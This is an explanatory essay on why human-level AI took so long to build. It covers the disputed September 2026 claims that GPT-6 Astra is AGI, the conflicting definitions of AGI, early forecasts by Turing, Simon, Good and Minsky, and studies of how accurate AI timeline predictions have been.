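# Why human-level artificial intelligence proved hard to build, and the shortcuts proposed

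## What counts as human-level general intelligence, and has it been reached?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle about the range of mental tasks a person can, at about a person's level. "Human-level AI" is another name for the same goal, with more emphasis on how well the machine performs. Researchers have been trying to build it since the 1950s, and many expected to succeed within a generation. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said the AGI era had begun, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said AGI had arrived. A number of researchers disagreed. Neither executive gave a definition, and existing definitions conflict.

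The goal of building human-level AI is older than the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace a person in essentially any operation that requires intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the same phrase in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition emphasized self-understanding, autonomous self-control and learning to solve problems that were new to the system. People already disagreed about whether to judge a machine by the work it does or by how it handles novelty.

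Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, which is separate from its level, or how well it does each of them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the first large language models as barely articulate yet general, since a user could ask them for almost anything and get some sort of attempt. AGI in the ordinary sense needs both breadth and a human level of skill. In recent years many people have also used the term for machines far above the human level, or for conscious ones, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser. Goertzel and the other early users of the term expected machines to surpass people eventually, but they called that later stage artificial superintelligence. Goertzel regards the human level as "an arbitrary point" on the way there.

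### Programs, networks and benchmarks

A symbolic program uses knowledge and rules that people have written out explicitly. A medical program might hold several hundred rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this infection", and a programmer who doubts one of its conclusions can look up the rules that led to it.

A neural network consists of many simple connected units, each of which combines the signals it receives and passes on a result. Each connection has a numerical strength, which training on examples sets. The network produces an answer to an example, and an algorithm measures how far that answer is from the right one, then shifts each strength slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After very many repetitions, the network can do the task, although nobody has written down how.

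A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text, typically by guessing the next word of a passage. Engineers usually train it further to follow instructions and to act, for example by operating software. GPT-6 Astra, the system at the centre of the September dispute, is a model of this sort. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 processors, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

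A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare systems. A well-known weakness is that a model's training text may include the questions or close variants of them, in which case its score reflects memory. Burnell and colleagues want developers to keep test questions private and outsiders to audit the results. They also want people to take the same test under the same conditions, because without a human score no one can tell what "human-level" would be.

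### Definitions that conflict

OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." How a system learned a job or how it does it makes no difference under this definition. The standard is demanding because the system has to outperform people, not just match them, but "most" still allows large gaps in what it can do. The definition doesn't specify whether to measure work by jobs, hours or wages, or whether to include the work of plumbers and nurses.

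Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raises a more basic objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She says that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold would move with the labour market even if the machine stayed the same. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools.

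François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued in 2019 that benchmark scores measure skill, not intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that a developer can produce skill with enough training data, and that this skill does not imply a general capacity to reason. If two players start with the same knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar game, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent. A machine that needed millions of examples to learn each job could therefore satisfy OpenAI's charter but do badly by Chollet's measure. A very quick learner that nobody had yet taught a job would do well by his measure but not satisfy the charter.

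In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind first presented their "Levels of AGI", which grade systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system exceeds everyone. The grade below Competent is "Emerging". The same grades apply to narrow systems, so AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that autonomy has a separate scale, so a system can earn a high grade without acting alone.

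Under this scheme, the general systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a different result from the same framework, "Competent" narrow AI and no level of AGI, so even people who use the scale still disagree. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scale treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five degrees of breadth, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision of the levels remain tied to DeepMind, which also builds systems that would be graded.

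DeepMind's 2026 framework is stricter about breadth. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They propose testing a system on each faculty and comparing its scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample, but one that fell below the median on a single faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, even if it excelled at the others. Such a gap might not matter under OpenAI's wording. As of March 2026 nobody could run the whole test, because good benchmarks were scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

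Some people with permissive definitions think AGI came years ago. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time already qualified, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser. He requires generality but no particular level of performance. His position is coherent and fits the literal meaning of "general", but it would count a system that did most things poorly as AGI, which is not what the field's founders hoped to build or what most people now fear or expect.

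### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The body of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, consists largely of test scores and product descriptions, and uses "AGI" only in benchmark names. But in a briefing for reporters, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

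He was vague about which definition he meant. In the briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The contract was an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which declaring AGI would have had commercial consequences. Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks from another outlet in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

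Brockman gave a fuller answer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. His criterion is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what that user needs. Whether it does so by changing its connection strengths or by writing notes to itself is, to him, a detail. He also predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That prediction is closer to a forecast of public opinion than to the test in OpenAI's charter, which would require evidence about most paid work. The launch post offers little such evidence. Its scores are for tasks on a computer, and Astra reached 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of its benchmarks of professional work.

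Within days Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". According to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Nvidia supplied the processors for Astra's training and stood to supply 400,000 more. This was Huang's second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that in the first he pointed to the popularity of AI agents, which is evidence of demand more than of intelligence. Huang's commercial interest does not make his claim false, but he offered no standard for checking it.

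The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* on 10 September 2026. The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test is generally accepted. It therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it has to do the jobs people are paid to do. DeepMind's levels and the ARC-AGI puzzles are more recent.

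The comparison was patchy because Astra's results bear on several proposed signs of general intelligence, but nobody had directly evaluated the model on others. For the imitation game, the society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against adding up the abilities of different systems. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it is weak evidence about the model that Brockman and Huang were discussing.

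Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, responded on the day of the launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the system impressive and probably a genuine advance, but doubted that it was AGI. Astra had scored near the maximum on the newest ARC-AGI benchmark in one of two test set-ups. Marcus denied that success there proves general intelligence, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. He thought the key question was how robust the new abilities were, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. This concern follows from his 2022 definition of AGI, recorded in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which requires a system to be "flexible and general" and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person. A model that usually succeeds but sometimes fails badly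 may pass a benchmark without meeting this standard. Marcus also pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. They had agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality, and as far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet completed any of them.

Other critics applied other standards. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive capabilities, and he was sure that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra cannot. By that measure, one lasting gap is enough to refute the claim that Astra is AGI. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the entire internet first, which is close to Chollet's view. Goertzel had used Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and did only what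 he could have done himself, though faster. His complaint counts against calling Astra AGI if the term requires originality, but it supports the label under OpenAI's charter, because doing a skilled person's work faster is one way of outperforming that person.

Johnson thinks the claim cannot be judged until AGI has a stable definition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had himself recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Both have a point, but the dispute is also about what Astra can do. Marcus and Walsh predicted things it would fail to do, and anyone with access to the model can test those predictions.

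### What a shortcut is

Even by the most generous dating, which counts the early language models, AGI took well over half a century to build. For much of that time, the plan was to work out how intelligence operates and then engineer it. Here, a shortcut means any route to human-level AI that takes the design, or the work of designing, from somewhere other than human engineers' own theory of intelligence. One could copy a working intelligence, for instance by scanning a brain and running the result on a computer or, as in some science fiction, by taking apart a machine that somebody else left behind. One could also rerun evolution in simulation, or hand the design work to an AI. Training a network on human writing is harder to classify, because engineers design the network and the training procedure, while people who never thought about AI supply most of the content. If any of these routes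 works, it lets people build intelligence without first understanding it, though it may still be slow or expensive.

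## What did the first AI researchers predict?

Several founders of AI research thought they could build human-level AI within a few decades, without a shortcut. For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked many early forecasts against the original texts. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have exaggerated some of the best-known forecasts.

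### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

Turing (1950) made the earliest of these forecasts in the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer could play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The computer would need to store about a billion binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes), some 6,000 times the capacity of the computer then running at Manchester.

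Turing's 70 per cent is the interrogator's chance of being right, so the machine has to succeed only 30 per cent of the time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reverses this in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, where he gives the machine a 70 per cent chance of fooling a person. An interrogator who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so Turing's target is fairly modest. It is also not quite a forecast of human-level AI, since five minutes of typed conversation covers little of what a person can do. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, but he expected that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines "without expecting to be contradicted".

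Turing was also optimistic about the labour required. As Brooks notes, he thought sixty programmers could do the job in fifty years. That is 3,000 programmer-years, less than many modern software systems have taken. The evidence the AGI Society listed for the Turing test came from GPT models, which OpenAI first released in 2018.

The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a funding proposal dated 31 August 1955. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted to bring ten people together for two months in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They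 expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems from that summer's work, but didn't promise a human-level machine by any date.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge the Dartmouth forecast wildly inaccurate, though they grant that it would have looked like the most reliable estimate of its time. The forecast could be judged more kindly, because "significant" has no fixed meaning and the first program to find proofs in logic dates from the same period. But John McCarthy, who is thought to have written most of the joint text, said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought," according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes.

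### Simon's ten years and twenty years

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke at a banquet in Pittsburgh for operations researchers, who used mathematics to plan things like production schedules. He published the talk jointly with Allen Newell, his partner in writing some of the first AI programs, as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

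Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's argument at length. He said operations researchers could handle a problem if they could state it in numbers and knew a procedure that would solve it. Most executive decisions don't meet those conditions. A manager drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to find words, and no known procedure will produce them. Simon said computers could now begin to work on such problems by using heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. He concluded that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

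He never said how many years "a visible future" was. His ten-year deadline applied to four narrower claims:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

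The chess claim came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, pointed out that even this was not an official title match. For the second claim, the closest match he could think of was a program's solution in 1996 of the Robbins problem, an algebra question that had been open since Herbert Robbins posed it in the 1930s. The program found the proof, but it had not discovered the theorem, because Robbins had already posed the question. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 is a much stronger candidate.

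The other two predictions, about music and psychology, are harder to judge. Simon had some evidence for the one about music. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and "a competent judge" had told him the results were interesting. Forty years later, Sullivan could not name a clear success. Whether the psychology prediction came true depends on what one accepts as a theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon as saying he regarded programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories in their own right, and they remark that this would be a bold claim for almost anyone else.

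Simon did not retract his predictions. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an exchange of emails with the computer scientist William Rapaport, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He had a point about the direction of progress, since computers did come to play chess and prove theorems. But the ten-year deadline made the predictions risky, and chess took forty years. Some people who knew the game had doubted the chess prediction at once. One of them, quoted in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, laughed when he read about the program behind it, because he "knew too much about chess".

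Simon made his other famous forecast in 1960, in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. He wrote that in twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do." Quoted alone, this is a prediction of human-level AI by 1980, but Muehlhauser points out that the surrounding paragraph is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* best at it. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because an hour of her legal work is worth more. Simon therefore expected people to keep jobs that require adapting to rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service.

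In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) quotes another passage of the essay, in which Simon says that people's greatest remaining advantages include the use of the brain "as a flexible general-purpose problem-solving device". Langlois thinks the essay as a whole has held up remarkably well. The context softens the famous line, but I don't think it cancels it, because comparative advantage still applies when one party is better at everything. Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do all work and that people would still do some of it. Most likely, he was very optimistic about what machines could technically do and much more careful about what they would do in practice.

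### Good's moving dates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, forecast human-level AI more often than anyone else of his generation, and his estimates changed over time. Good (1959) guessed that "a really useful" artificial brain would take twenty years to build, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. He was assuming that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

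Three years later, Good (1962) was more exact. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. More money would then buy the intelligence of a baby, and a little more would buy that of a baby Newton, which people could educate and put to work designing better machines. He predicted "all this" for 1978 and estimated the cost at about 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten.

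In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) was vaguer and now thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Such a machine would be far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected one within a few decades, and Muehlhauser gives his date as about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Good's central date had therefore moved sixteen years later in the eight years since 1962.

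Part of the shift might come from the change of target from a useful brain to a superhuman one. It can't be a large part, because Good thought the two targets were close. He thought a machine with ordinary human abilities would probably become ultraintelligent at double the cost.

He was more accurate about what the machine would be like. In 1965 he expected a very large artificial neural network that ran many operations in parallel, learned partly from reward and punishment, and handled ordinary language with ease. This broadly describes a modern language model, although he also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters.

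### Minsky, and a quotation he denied

Marvin Minsky, another author of the Dartmouth proposal, was 33 when he said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." No machine had done so by the time he died in 2016. The word "may" makes this a weak claim, but he was firmer in 1967. He was "convinced" that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

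The most dramatic forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months after it reached genius level, its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach added that other researchers thought this timetable wishful and said they needed fifteen years.

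Muehlhauser collects the evidence against the quotation. Minsky denied it and wrote a long rebuttal when the article came out, and in a later interview he said Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said Darrach described seeing the robot, Shakey, hurry from office to office, although the team was changing computers during his visit and demonstrated nothing. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but one historian says it could barely get down a straight corridor.

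None of this proves that Minsky never said something similar, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled that he had shared McCarthy's view at the time, that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky repeating that line is from 1981. The earliest from McCarthy himself is from 1977, when he said "five to 500 years" and that the work would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. Still, the *Life* quotation is not reliable evidence of what Minsky believed, because he denied it at the time, a colleague supported him, and the reporter got much else wrong. His 1967 statement is better evidence of his optimism because he published it himself.

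The table converts the main forecasts into calendar years, counting a generation as 25 to 30 years.

| Forecast | Claim | Date implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Evidence comes from GPT models, the first of them from 2018 |
| McCarthy and colleagues, 1955 | Significant advance on at least one of several problems | Summer 1956 | Short of McCarthy's expectations |
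| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer as world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | No human-level machine by then |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | No such machine by then |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines and transform science | 1978 | No such machine by then |
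| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | No such machine by then |
| Minsky, 1967 | Problem of AI "substantially solved" | 1992 to 1997 | Not solved by then |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | No such machine by then |

### How typical the optimists were

Most early AI researchers never published a date for human-level AI. Muehlhauser suggests that the sceptics among them may have had less reason to write about timing. If so, the published forecasts make the field look more confident than it was.

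Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy and Minsky, but in 1961 he told a panel that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success". He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job of its own, and that such a machine might be very hard to invent. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

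At the same panel, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was almost completely false because it was static. Pierce, who admitted he was no expert on computers, was not persuaded. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

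In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider thought machines might "in due course" outdo the brain at most of its functions, but he left the date almost completely open. He expected a period of close partnership between people and computers first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. That left about fifteen years for the partnership, though Licklider said the fifteen might be "10 or 500".

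Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, conducted the first survey in 1972, questioning 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He found that 27 per cent expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). So only about a quarter held a view like Minsky's, though a majority expected success by 2022. Michie apparently didn't ask how confident they were, and a small sample taken near the end of the boom can't show what researchers had thought in 1960. Firschein and colleagues (1973), who reprinted his results, described machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought.

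### Why they expected success

Chess was one reason for the early predictions. Many researchers believed that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. A program that played great chess would then contain the core of human intellect, and programmers could apply the same principles to other work. A 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes points out a flaw that people could already have noticed in 1957: some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and some brilliant people play mediocre chess.

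Unlike some other optimists, I. J. Good avoided this mistake. He valued chess programs because they were fairly easy to write and shed some light on the larger problem. But he saw that a machine might beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory", so he proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game to make memorised openings useless.

The early programs also worked, up to a point. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in logic, and followed it with the General Problem Solver. These programs used methods that people use, rather than trying every possibility. They could look for a step that would reduce the distance to the goal, work backward from the goal, or set up a smaller goal on the way. The chapter *Allen Newell* in *This Could Be Important* explains that this impressed people so much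 because, since Aristotle, they had regarded reasoning as "the glory of human intelligence". If a machine could already reason, the rest ought to be easier. Licklider mentions another program that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the speed of Brooklyn high school students, and made similar errors.

Simon told his audience in 1957 that examples of this kind were "still very few". Newell spent much of his later career on the weaknesses of the early programs. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), after the first burst of work he concentrated on the inflexibility that kept these programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

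The optimists also expected to understand the mind soon. Another history that Muehlhauser quotes says researchers did ask how they could make a machine think like a human without knowing how humans think, but most considered this a minor problem that would take only a few years to solve. Simon said in 1957 that research was already "dissolving the mystery" of how people solve vague problems. Good believed that introspection gave researchers a way to analyse conscious thought. Shannon disagreed. He said a computer can imitate any machine that someone can describe exactly, but nobody could describe the brain's circuits or even how its individual parts worked.

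Several of them also thought the computers were nearly good enough. In 1955 there were only a handful in the world, with at most a few tens of kilobytes of memory, yet McCarthy and colleagues wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs", not a lack of machine capacity. In 1961 Minsky said he doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but that it was still possible. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. If the field mainly lacked good ideas about programming, a small group of clever people might come up with them in ten years. Hans Moravec and others later based their forecasts on the growth of computing power, and their dates were further in the future.

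### The boom of the 1980s and the "AI winter"

Optimism faded during the 1970s. When Danny Hillis, who later designed parallel computers, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, he found it in "explosive growth" and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that". Many researchers gave up on general problem-solvers and turned to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job.

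Expert systems made money. The computer manufacturer DEC used one called R1 to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated 40 million dollars a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and another 500 in development. In the 1980s the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own.

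Muehlhauser concludes that the interest in expert systems in the 1980s was mostly not a second wave of predictions about human-level AI, despite the talk of "intelligent computers". Investors were buying programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in one field. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but spent most of its length on how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Two years later the same writer reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, another senior researcher, thought expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

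There were also few forecasts of human-level AI in these years. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three rest on trends in computing power, not the success of expert systems. The collection omits *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), which estimated dates for six milestones, ending in machines with capacities well beyond those of one person. Forecasts would still be scarce if a few such omissions were added, because the expert-system companies were not selling human-level AI.

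Researchers who remembered the 1960s were uneasy about the boom. Patrick Winston, who ran the MIT laboratory, told *Fortune* that when money had been scarce the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared another round of romantic expectations and disappointment. In 1984 senior AI scientists held a panel on the danger. The moderator, Drew McDermott, described a "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years, and urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter". AI researchers introduced the phrase as a warning when business was near its peak. Historians now also use it for the funding cuts of about 1973, which in Britain followed the critical Lighthill report.

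## Are predictions of human-level AI reliably too early?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. The joke implies that forecasters keep choosing a date about twenty years ahead and that they are always wrong. Anyone with a list of forecasts can count how many chose that date. It is harder to tell whether forecasters are biased towards early dates, because until AGI arrives, every forecast that comes due will have been too early, and none can be shown to be too late. A forecast of AGI by 1980, for example, failed when 1981 began. In a 2009 conversation quoted in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "a few thousand years" a more reasonable estimate than several decades, and only the arrival of AGI could prove him wrong.

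### The twenty-year cluster

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the joke in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster put the chance at 50 per cent, or the median answer from a group of experts. When forecasters had dated only a superhuman or slightly subhuman machine, he left the date unadjusted. He also had to interpret phrases like "during this century", which could mean a range or a deadline.

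The forecast dates were scattered, often fifty years apart, but many put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. These included 21 of the 62 forecasts (34 per cent) that the paper attributes to experts and 13 of the 33 it attributes to non-experts. The joke therefore has some basis, although nearly two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside that range. By 2012 fifteen forecasts had failed, and they were spread much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasters were repeating the old errors, but fifteen is a small sample, and the other 80 dates were still in the future.

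A popular explanation for the bulge is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that the forecast can't fail during the researcher's career. The paper also tested a rival idea, the "Maes–Garreau law", which says that people predict AI for about the end of their own lives, when it might save them from dying. Of the 55 forecasts for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 dated AI to within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the paper rejected the idea.

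### A misread column

The paper also claimed that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this was a mistake, and both authors agreed. The published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread the label "expert authority", which described how a forecaster had arrived at a date. It seems to have covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgement and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. The label applied to 62 entries, exactly the number of "experts" in the paper.

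As a result, Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert and Ben Goertzel did not. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then counted again, sorting the forecasters by occupation.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
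| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the groups do differ. People who worked specifically on AGI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the subject because they already thought success was near. The recount compares dates and not accuracy, so it doesn't establish which explanation is right or whether experts predict better than other people. The mistaken claim still circulates, partly because Armstrong and colleagues repeated it in 2014, before Grace found the error.

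The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts by individuals in a version of the same collection and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, and 18 by a close circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, whose contractors assembled the collection and whose website published most of the interviews. A sample of machine-learning researchers might have given quite different dates.

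Kruel's interviews may account for a good part of the bulge. According to MIRI, nineteen of the experts he questioned gave full numerical answers, and their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035, about 23 years away at the time.

### Why the date is hard to forecast

Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument for distrusting these forecasts, one that doesn't depend on the misread column. Psychologists have found that quick feedback is one of the most important conditions for reliable expert judgement. Weather forecasters get it the next day, but someone who predicts AGI for 2045 makes that forecast once and may not live to see the result, so they have no chance to learn from it.

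Experts also do better when they agree on what they are judging, but AI forecasters do not agree on what would count as success, and they have no dependable signs that it is close. Good warned in the 1960s against reading too much into a win at chess, yet in 1976 he wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of an ultraintelligent machine. Programs later reached that strength without bringing people close to such a machine.

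Breaking a problem into parts usually makes it easier to estimate, too. A builder can estimate the foundations, walls and roof separately, but there is no agreed list of parts for AGI. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", meaning a lot of work of a known kind, and insight. People estimate grind tolerably well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. Insight is harder to estimate. In their example, mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

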